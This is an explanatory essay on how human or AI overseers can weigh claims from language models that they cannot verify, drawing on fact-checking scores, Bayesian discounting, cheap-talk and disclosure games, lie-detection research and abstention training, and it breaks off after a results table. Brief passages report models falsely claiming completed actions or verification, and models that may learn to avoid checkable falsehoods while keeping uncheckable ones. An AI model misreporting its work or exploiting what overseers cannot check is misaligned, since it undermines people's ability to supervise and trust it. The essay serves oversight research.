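# What overseers should do with AI claims they cannot verify

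## Claims an overseer cannot check

Large language models get much of their behavior from judgments of their output. A developer first trains a model to predict text. People or other models then grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once the model is in use, people judge its output again to decide whether to act on it. An overseer is the person or AI system that judges the model's output in either setting.

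All of this assumes that the overseer can tell good output from bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the worry that RLHF and related methods rely on people evaluating outputs, which may come to exceed what people understand. But trouble starts well before that point. Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, can put hundreds of claims into one document, and *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking a single claim can take hours. An overseer with an afternoon will check a few and must do something about the rest. The rest are unverifiable for that overseer, meaning that it cannot show them to be true or false with the time, access and skill it has, though many of them may be true.

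Researchers study this general problem as scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a model that knows more or can do more than the overseer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Amodei and colleagues worried about how to make a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues had in mind systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the field among its research priorities but warns that the same techniques could help push capabilities past what people can reliably monitor. Several proposals bring in a second model, as in debate, where two models argue before a weaker judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited scenarios but no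 documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

### Believing a claim and rewarding it

An overseer who cannot verify a claim has to decide how far to believe it and, if the overseer also supplies the training signal, how much to reward it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws this distinction between research that uses oversight to train a model and a person deciding whether to accept one finished answer.

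The reward for a claim should not depend only on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose an engineer thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true. That estimate is enough to tell the engineer what to believe and to plan around, but it does little to settle the reward, because the reward changes what the model writes next time. Rewarding untestable claims generously will lead the model to make more of them, while treating them harshly will discourage true and useful claims along with false ones.

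A rule for deciding which claims to rely on can work less well for labelling training data, as the protocol of Zhang and colleagues shows. A person questions a model about one claim and checks the details it supplies. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. This is defensible as a rule for what to rely on, since its main purpose is to keep out false claims. It would be much harder to defend as a way to label training data, because a true claim that was merely slow to check would get the same label as a claim that failed a check.

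### Seven claims about failing batteries

In an invented case, a company asks an AI agent why some cells in its bank of storage batteries failed early. The agent's report makes 20 claims. An engineer with a week and the maintenance logs, but no laboratory, confirms 12 of them, mostly temperatures, serial numbers and dates. Another claim puts a firmware update in March, but the logs show it in May. The engineer can neither confirm nor refute the other seven.

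| Claim in the agent's report | What stops the engineer |
|---|---|
| The failed cells have lithium deposits on the anode | Cost: a laboratory must open the cells |
| One supplier's electrolyte contains too much water | Cost: it needs chemical analysis |
| A 90-page derivation rules out the cooling system | Difficulty: the reasoning is too long to follow |
| At least 30 more cells will fail within a year | The outcome lies in the future |
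| The replacement cells will keep 90% of their capacity for a year | The outcome lies in the future |
| With slower charging last winter, the cells would have survived | The claim is counterfactual |
| In an unlogged session, the agent repeated its analysis and got the same result | Only the agent had access to the facts |

An overseer could settle the two laboratory claims by paying for the lab work, so they are the easiest of the seven to settle. But cost is a serious obstacle at scale, even for easy material that needs no laboratory. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have people split up and label a single AI-written biography of 100 to 150 words.

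An engineer who lacks the mathematics might not be able to check the derivation even with another week. Samuel Bowman considered the extreme case in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. His version of debate does not work if the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. His example was a proof that requires going through an exponential number of cases. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs, can sometimes do the checking instead, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim somebody cared about.

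Forecasts need only patience, though patience is no use to someone who has to order new cells on Friday. The counterfactual claim is worse off, because last winter happened once and with fast charging. The engineer could charge similar cells slowly next winter and learn something about batteries in general, but this would be evidence about a neighboring claim. (A forecast can also turn into a counterfactual. If the company never installs the replacement cells, nobody will find out how they would have lasted.)

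Some fact-checking tools count counterfactuals as verifiable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) borrows a prompt from an earlier benchmark. The prompt classifies "if X were to happen, then Y would occur" as verifiable but excludes hypothetical claims that state no condition. The model applies this test to the wording of the claim alone, without outside evidence, so the test identifies claims that are specific enough to check. The claim about slower charging would presumably pass, even though no record could settle it.

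The claim about the unlogged session is hard to check simply because nobody kept a record. With a log, the engineer could confirm or refute it in minutes. Models do make false claims of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for misleading final messages in coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions and of verification. OpenAI says it gives these messages special attention because a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it.

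### Unverified, unverifiable and false

People often confuse the terms for the leftover claims. An *unverified* claim is one that nobody has confirmed or refuted, perhaps because nobody tried. A claim is *unverifiable for this overseer* if the overseer could not settle it with the resources available. It is *unverifiable by anyone* if no available person, instrument or record could settle it, which is probably true of the claim about last winter's charging, and of the one about the unlogged session if it left no trace. These three terms describe people's access to evidence, whereas *false* describes the claim itself, so a claim can be both false and unverifiable. Even the "contradicted" claim about the firmware is false only if the maintenance log is right.

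Whether an overseer can verify a claim can depend on which sources they have. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checks AI-written claims about the retailer Home Depot against a fixed set of sources. One memo gives an average ticket of $89.11. The sources contain no directly matching figure, so the claim is classified as unverified, though a reader with more documents might be able to settle it. Another claim, that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth, is classified as refuted because the filing does disclose it.

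Overseers may be tempted to treat a claim as refuted when the evidence merely doesn't mention it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *FEVER*, where people labelled 185,445 claims against Wikipedia as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Their example was "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't settle the claim, because people can hold two citizenships. The guidelines therefore asked for "not enough info" unless there was more explicit evidence, such as a refused citizenship application. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives an AI judge the same instruction as a hard rule: if the evidence does not mention something, the verdict is "insufficient", never "refuted". Without this rule, a naive judge overstates the share of claims that are false.

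That rule concerns what counts as proof, but an overseer should also estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Someone who has read only that Shakira is a Colombian singer should think it very unlikely that she is a Canadian citizen. A claim labeled "not enough info" can have almost any probability of being true.

What an overseer can verify also depends on the help available, and the boundary is less clear than the labels suggest. An expert working alone can fail to check a claim that is checkable in principle, then succeed with better help. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in areas where each had published as first author. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. These figures imply that they missed at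 least about a quarter of the planted errors, although they were qualified, paid to be careful and aware of hidden tests. The same specialists then acted as auditors, comparing an AI agent's verdict and evidence with the existing label whenever the two disagreed. After four rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%.

How people divide up the work can matter as much as who does it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of checking a claim about the product of two matrices, using assumed figures for mental load. Five small randomized checks meet the error targets, but multiplying out the matrices with the same total effort does not.

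### What fact-checking tools do with the remainder

Automated fact-checkers need a rule for handling claims like the seven, and their makers have chosen quite different rules. Since a fact-checker's score can also serve as a training reward, the choice of rule can affect a model's training as well as its score.

When researchers moved from checking single sentences to checking long AI answers, they stopped using Thorne and colleagues' third label for a while. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, breaks an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and reports the percentage that a chosen source supports. The method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies checked against Wikipedia partly because that assumption roughly holds there. Even so, the "not supported" claims were of several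 kinds. Of the 30 they examined from the search engine Perplexity, only 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven gave facts that were missing from a page that should have mentioned them, such as an actor's donations to charity, and five were subjective.

SAFE, a 2024 tool by Wei and colleagues, checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia but, like the earlier tool, extracts every claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both tools treat every claim as one that evidence could prove or disprove. They found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only statements about particular events or states, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction.

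This deals with sentences that were never factual claims, but not with the larger problem of factual claims that the available evidence cannot settle. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's extracted claims with search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups as "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. That is convenient for scoring, but almost all the claims labeled "unsupported" had not been shown to be wrong. One of them was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results contained no mention of this, but a historian might well have known whether it was true.

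Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, brought a third label back. Their "undecidable" covers claims that lack context or rest on outdated knowledge, claims that current web searches cannot settle, and plausible but unverifiable combinations of known facts. In their hallucination score an undecidable claim weighs half as much as an unsupported one:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all verifiable claims)

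The researchers chose one half after manual analysis, and this value strongly affects the results. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had a lower share of unsupported claims than the other models they examined but the highest share of undecidable ones, largely because it often used adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". Its factual precision, the share of claims with support, was equal to or lower than that of the smaller Llama model.

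The battery report shows how much these conventions differ. The calculations below use all 20 claims as extracted, with the engineer's findings as the evidence.

| Scoring rule | Result for the battery report |
|---|---|
| Supported claims as a share of all claims | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Supported claims, with the seven left out | 12 / 13 = 92% |
| Contradicted claims as a share of all claims | 1 / 20 = 5% |
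| FactBench hallucination score | (1 + 3.5) / √20 ≈ 1.01 |

If all seven claims had been verified, the FactBench score would have been 0.22. VeriScore would give a precision of about 60%, because most of the seven describe definite events or states, so it would extract them and then label them "unsupported".

Another reason to be careful with any one of these numbers is that a model's score on one task need not predict its score on another. Song and colleagues scored 16 models on several kinds of writing and found that the rankings correlated only imperfectly across tasks. GPT-4o outscored the small open model Mistral 7B (version 0.2) 56.7 to 30.0 on biographies but scored lower, 51.5 to 54.8, on ordinary user requests. VeriScore also depends on whether an answer contains enough supported claims, so answer length may explain some of the reversal.

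Those systems date from 2018 to 2024, and practice in 2026 is still divided. Most of the newer research tools keep a middle category. Huang and colleagues use "inconclusive". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses three verdicts because a forced choice between support and refutation misclassifies claims when the scientific evidence is incomplete or conflicting. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which grades AI-written financial research, publishes a "non-verification rate" alongside its factuality and hallucination rates. For the battery report, that rate would be 35%. Publishing the rate seems the most informative practice because it shows readers how much of a report nobody could check.

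Others keep the category only for part of the process. When *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) labels part of a complex sentence "not enough information", it rewrites that part as a fuller claim and searches again. For the main comparison with rival tools, it merges whatever remains unresolved with the refuted claims. *NewsBench* (2026), on AI-written news answers, filters for verifiable claims and sorts them into supported and unsupported.

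According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a grading model with web access looks for factual errors, and the company publishes the percentage of claims in which it identifies one. The description includes no category for claims the grader could not settle. If OpenAI counts these as containing no identified error, as the wording suggests, the battery report has an error rate of 5% and its seven open claims count the same as confirmed ones. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. That is a large improvement in detectable mistakes, but the published figures do not show whether the share of uncheckable claims rose or fell over the same period. Documentation has not improved with the newer model. In Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain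 that the GPT-6 Astra system card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Verdicts like "supported" and "inconclusive" don't show how sure the model was. An overseer who cannot check a claim might still find a stated probability useful, provided the model is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% turn out true.

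Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims in the battery report are true. An agent that gave each claim a 75% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the engineer decide which ones to doubt.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower is better. Suppose the agent gave 80% to each of its two forecasts. A year later, more than 30 further cells have failed, as predicted, but the replacement cells have dropped below 90% of their capacity. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.34. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the agent's confidence made its score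 worse here. Two forecasts are little evidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% twice, about independent events, will see exactly one of them come true 32% of the time.

What makes the Brier score attractive for training is that it is a *proper* scoring rule: stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes a claim with probability *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

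*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster reports, and the squared difference is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. If the forecaster's real belief is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.20.

Every step of this calculation subtracts a known outcome. Overseers will learn the outcomes of the two forecasts within a year, and those of the laboratory claims if somebody pays for the tests, but they will never learn whether the claim about last winter's charging was true. A model's calibration figure therefore describes its confidence only on claims that somebody eventually settled.

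## Believing unverified claims less

The simplest way for an overseer to handle an unverifiable claim is to discount it, giving it less weight than its confident wording suggests. In the battery report, the agent states flatly that the failed cells have lithium deposits on the anode. An engineer who discounts this claim treats it as something the agent wrote, and asks how often similar agents make such claims when the claims are false. An assertion is evidence only if the agent would have been less likely to make it if it were false.

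### What an assertion is worth

Suppose the engineer gave the lithium claim a probability of 0.30 before opening the report, because deposits explain about three in ten early failures in batteries of this type. Suppose also that an agent of this kind asserts such a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

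P(true | asserted) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Now suppose the agent blames lithium 90% of the time whatever the facts. The same formula gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30, the engineer's original estimate. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls this kind of signal "neutral". It is equally likely in every state of the world, so it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

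Only the ratio of the two rates matters, which is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Confident wording doesn't raise the ratio if the agent writes just as confidently when it is wrong. Repeating a claim adds little evidence, because an agent that has made a mistake once will probably repeat it in the summary. An engineer who counted the second statement as fresh evidence would multiply by 3 again and reach 0.79, which is too high. Several claims that all rest on one faulty diagnosis also add little evidence beyond the first.

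So far the calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone can check the claim. Linking it to checking requires an assumption about how training shaped the model's behavior. Graders can penalize the false claims they catch, so a model may learn to avoid those while continuing to make false claims that graders miss. If the agent asserted *checkable* falsehoods of the same sort only 5% of the time, its assertion of a checkable claim would raise the engineer's belief from 0.30 to 0.89. The discount for uncheckability would then be the drop from 0.89 to 0.56. If the two error rates were equal, uncheckable claims would need no discount beyond the one for the model's general unreliability.

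People often confuse ignoring an unverified claim with treating it as false. If the engineer ignores the agent's assertion, the probability they give the claim stays at 0.30. Treating the claim as false lowers that probability to near zero, which needs a much stronger justification. For the assertion to lower it from 0.30 to 0.05, the agent would have to be about eight times as likely to make the claim when it was false as when it was true. Such an agent would be very useful, since the engineer could believe the opposite of what it wrote. Fact-checking tools that group unsettled claims with refuted ones treat the unsettled claims as false, at least for scoring, but nothing in Bayes' rule supports believing that they are false.

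If an agent's assertions carry information, an overseer can also learn from what it leaves out. With the 90% and 30% rates, if the agent were asked for a diagnosis and did not mention lithium, the engineer's belief would fall from 0.30 to about 0.06.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Their interests overlap but need not coincide. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

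Precision is the first thing overseers should stop trusting in claims they can't verify, as a small example shows. Suppose the severity of the battery fault is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The engineer wants a response that matches the severity, but training has biased the agent toward alarm, so it favors a response 0.1 higher than the engineer does. If the engineer believed exact figures, the agent could add 0.1 to each one and get the response it favors, so the engineer shouldn't believe them.

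A less precise report can still be credible. Suppose the agent reports only whether the severity is above or below 0.3, and the engineer responds at the middle of the reported range, with 0.15 or 0.65. When the severity is 0.3, the agent favors a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the lower response when the severity is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it gains nothing by misreporting. With a slant of 0.25 or more, no informative report is credible.

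Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides' interests are identical, but if their interests are directly opposed, as in a zero-sum game, talk is worth no more than "babbling", meaning messages unrelated to the truth.

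This is an argument for reading claims coarsely when an overseer suspects a mild slant. The claim "At least 30 more cells will fail within a year" might be good evidence that many more cells will fail, but poor evidence that the number will reach 30.

Overseers should also be wary of ignoring all unverifiable claims. If a receiver disregards every message, the sender has no reason to make its messages informative, and the receiver is then right to disregard them. Milgrom found an equilibrium like this in his model of a salesman and a buyer, and dismissed it as unnatural because no sensible buyer would ignore precise information about a product. But the salesman in his model could not lie. If the salesman can lie freely, as in cheap talk, nothing in the message itself gives the buyer a reason to start listening.

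The theory's main weakness here is that Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the truth and chooses its message for effect, while language models are often mistaken. The 30% in the Bayesian calculation covers both honest error and slant, so that calculation is the better guide when an overseer can't tell one from the other.

### When the model could have shown evidence

Sometimes a speaker could back up a claim but doesn't. Milgrom studied this case in what he called a persuasion game. A salesman paid by commission has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

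Suppose products come in five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, and every seller has a certificate showing the grade. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would expect a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show theirs. The remaining sellers would then average 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. In the end, buyers correctly assume that any seller who doesn't show a certificate has a 1. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism" and proved that it leads the salesman to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. He credited Sanford Grossman, whose version appeared in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

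In a variant of the game that is closer to the engineer's week, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favorable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. An overseer who lets an agent choose which of its claims to document should probably make a similar assumption about the undocumented ones.

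All this depends on several premises:

- The speaker has evidence to show if the claim is true.
- The speaker cannot forge evidence, and showing it costs nothing.
- The speaker wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible, and the listener knows this.
- The listener can tell when the speaker is holding something back.

Milgrom conceded that the last premise is extreme. His buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

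The first premise does the most damage when it fails. Let *e* be the probability that, if the claim were true, the agent would have had evidence for it and shown it. Assume that no evidence exists for a false claim, and set aside whatever the bare assertion conveys. An engineer who started at 0.30 and sees no evidence should then believe the claim with probability

0.30(1 − *e*) / (1 − 0.30*e*).

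With *e* at 0.9 this is about 0.04, so the missing evidence counts heavily against the claim. With *e* at 0.1 it is 0.28, and with *e* at zero it stays at 0.30. The agent could not open a battery cell, so the engineer learns nothing from the lack of a photograph of lithium deposits, and a listener who assumed the worst would be wrong.

The claim about water in one supplier's electrolyte might be different. If the agent had access to the supplier's test certificates, and those normally record water content, the engineer should wonder why the report doesn't cite one. The counterfactual claim about last winter's charging is more like the lithium claim, since the agent had no record to attach. So an overseer needs to know what the model had access to for each claim before drawing the worst-case inference about it.

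A language model can also fabricate a plausible citation or data table as easily as it can make a bare assertion, and an AI overseer may be bad at resisting such evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5, judged misinformation. Their accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% in relative terms when refined fabricated evidence accompanied the hard cases. The disclosure argument therefore applies only to evidence that the overseer can trace to a source outside the model.

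People are also less skeptical than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when senders withheld information.

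The point about feedback matters most here because overseers get none on claims that stay unverifiable, whereas a shopper who keeps buying from sellers who disclose nothing eventually learns what their silence means. The experiment used a stylized game and human players, but it gives some reason to expect that overseers left to their own judgment will discount the model's claims too little when it could have shown evidence.

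### Do liars avoid checkable details?

In psychology, Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the "verifiability approach" to detecting lies in 2014. It builds on the idea that if liars avoid details an investigator could check, a shortage of such details would be a warning sign. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* explains that liars think a detailed story sounds honest, but every detail could get them caught. They can reduce this risk by giving plenty of details that nobody can check. In an example from *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a suspect who claims to have been alone in her kitchen gives the police less to check than one who claims to have been on the number 25 bus.

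In these studies, a detail counts as verifiable if, for instance, it involves an identifiable witness, a camera recording or a card payment. Researchers count such details in true and false statements and report the difference between the averages in standard deviations, written *d* or *g*. Truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars in two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena and Caso (2021) found a difference of 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) reported a difference of 0.49 across 28 comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74).

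The prediction that liars give more unverifiable details has less support. Palena and Caso found that the number of such details did not separate liars from truth tellers. The second meta-analysis found no evidence that liars give more of them, but its data on this point were close to uninformative, so the question is open. On present evidence, the warning sign is a lack of checkable material, and an investigator can infer little from the presence of uncheckable material, such as the seven open claims in the battery report.

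The method's developers argue that it works better when liars know about it. Under an "information protocol", the interviewer tells everyone in advance to include details that the investigator can check. Honest people can then add real witnesses and receipts, while liars have few to add. According to the review *Verbal Lie Detection*, the difference between the two groups rises to 0.80 with this protocol.

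That figure deserves some caution, because the research comes mostly from a few laboratories. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) cited a count of 13 published reports on the method, all co-authored by at least one of its three originators. They then ran what may have been the first fully independent test. Of their 72 participants, 34 stole and copied an exam on a university campus, while 38 went about their normal business. Everyone was then warned that the interviewer would check whether the details of their statement could be verified, and wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Those judged credible would enter a draw for €35.

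| Average number of details | Truth tellers | Liars | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38, against the prediction |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

The main effect appeared again, but it was less than half the original study's 1.14. Because every participant got the warning, the experiment could not show whether warning people helps. The warning also may not have worried the liars much, since only 46% of participants thought it likely that anyone would check.

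As the table shows, counting all the details worked better than counting only the verifiable ones. Verschuere and colleagues found the same in the original data and asked whether coding for verifiability adds anything. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* replies that total detail is impractical as a test, partly because investigators often have no time to transcribe an interview and count. That objection has little force for AI reports, which are already text. But the amount of detail is still a poor cue in them, because a language model will write as much detail as the prompt requests.

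Even for people, an effect of this size is weak evidence about a single statement. Verschuere and colleagues note that with a difference of 0.5, a randomly chosen truth teller gives more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and an investigator initially thinks a statement is 50% likely to be honest. Learning only that it has fewer verifiable details than the midpoint between the two groups' averages should lower that to about 40%.

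Applying it to language models instead of suspects weakens it further. The dilemma exists only for a speaker who knows the story is false and fears a check, so an honestly mistaken model doesn't face it. Models can also supply checkable details with very little effort. The battery agent could copy any number of correct serial numbers and temperatures from the logs without supporting its diagnosis. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes a human case with the same structure, in which a source sent on a mission may be able to prove they were at the location but not what happened there. The engineer's 12 confirmed claims are a bit like proof that the source was there.

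### Marking quotations for a judge

AI researchers have tried marking which quotations in an AI's argument are verified, so that a judge can discount the others. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't see. The debaters could quote the text, and the system marked each quotation as verified if it appeared there and unverified if not. AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate.

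*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports in an appendix that, with the first set of prompts, the AI judge believed quotations marked as unverified just as much as those marked as verified. The researchers rewrote the instructions to explain the marks and added advice for the judge's reasoning stage. They then tested the judge by turning one side's quotations into unverified ones. Accuracy was high when they did this to the debater arguing for the wrong answer and low when they did it to the debater arguing for the right answer.

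The researchers took this as success, and for their purpose it was, because a debater who invents quotations ought to lose. But the second result is also a clean demonstration of what discounting costs. The right answer was still right, and the judge turned against it because its support lacked a mark. In the debates themselves this is tolerable, since an honest debater can usually find a genuine quotation. It would be much less tolerable for claims like the one about lithium, where the honest agent has nothing to quote. (A verified mark also guarantees only that the words appear in the text. A debater can still quote accurately and argue badly.)

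### What discounting costs

The main objection to discounting is that it discards true and valuable claims. This is a serious concern because a model that knows more than its overseer is most useful where the overseer can't check its claims. How much an overseer loses depends on which kind of discounting they use and what else they can do.

In the lithium example, with invented costs, new charging settings would cost $20,000 and would save $60,000 in cells if the claim is true, but nothing if it is false. Changing the settings is therefore worthwhile if the claim is more than one-third likely to be true. A laboratory could open a few cells and settle the matter for $5,000. The table gives the expected gain from four ways of treating the agent's assertion. It assumes that the agent has the 90% and 30% rates from before, so the claim really is about 56% likely to be true.

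| Treatment of the assertion | Probability used | Expected gain, no laboratory | Expected gain, laboratory available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it at its word | 0.95 | $13,750 (change settings) | $13,750 (change settings, skip the test) |
| Discount it by Bayes' rule | 0.56 | $13,750 (change settings) | $17,500 (test first) |
| Ignore it | 0.30 | $0 (do nothing) | $17,500 (test first) |
| Treat it as false | 0 | $0 (do nothing) | $0 (do nothing) |

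The objection is right about the last row. An engineer who treats unverified claims as false gives up $17,500 by not even sending the cells to the laboratory. The objection is partly right about ignoring the assertion, which costs $13,750 when no test is available and nothing when one is. It does not apply to discounting by Bayes' rule, which does at least as well as every alternative in both columns. Believing the agent outright also loses money, because the engineer skips a test worth paying for. If the agent blamed lithium 90% of the time whatever the actual cause, an engineer who believed it would lose $2,000 on average, while one who discounted properly would pay for the test and gain $7,000.

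A harder version of the objection is that nobody knows the 90% and the 30%. An overseer can only estimate them from the model's record on settled claims, but the decision is not very sensitive to them. If the 90% is held fixed and no laboratory is available, changing the settings is worthwhile as long as the agent makes the claim less than about 77% of the time when it is false. If a laboratory is available, testing first is the best choice whenever that rate is above about 13%. For claims that someone could test at a modest price, a rough discount will often lead to the same decision as an exact one. The numbers matter more for claims that nobody can test before the decision is due, such as a forecast about the replacement cells that the company has to order on Friday.

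## Asking the model to abstain or state its confidence

An overseer who discounts a model's claims has to estimate its error rates from outside, but the model may contain better information about which of its claims are unreliable. The overseer can try to use that information by asking the model to abstain (answer "I don't know") when it is unsure, or to attach a probability to each claim.

### Why models guess

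A student should never leave a blank on an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are always in this position, because developers tune them to do well on benchmarks and most benchmarks score this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a made-up claim.

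Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Errors like this begin when a model first learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai's team expects the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but ordinary scoring favors guessing. The team doubts that special tests for hallucination will change this while the main benchmarks still rank a model that always guesses above an otherwise identical one that admits doubt.

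### The confidence threshold

Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence level. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer above *t* and abstain below it. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. Setting *t* to zero removes the penalty for wrong answers, as in an ordinary exam.

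Ideally the penalty for an error would reflect its real harm. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical because the harm varies between users, and they would accept even an arbitrary threshold as long as it is stated in the question.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer has not been enough to make them abstain more often. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and announced penalties of up to 100 points per error. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed either figure.

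### Putting the penalty into training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. Their training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Abstentions are therefore reinforced when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, because the average is then below zero, while the model learns to answer when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. A reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions can't teach the model to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.

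The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Errors and abstentions both −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention worth 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention worth +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

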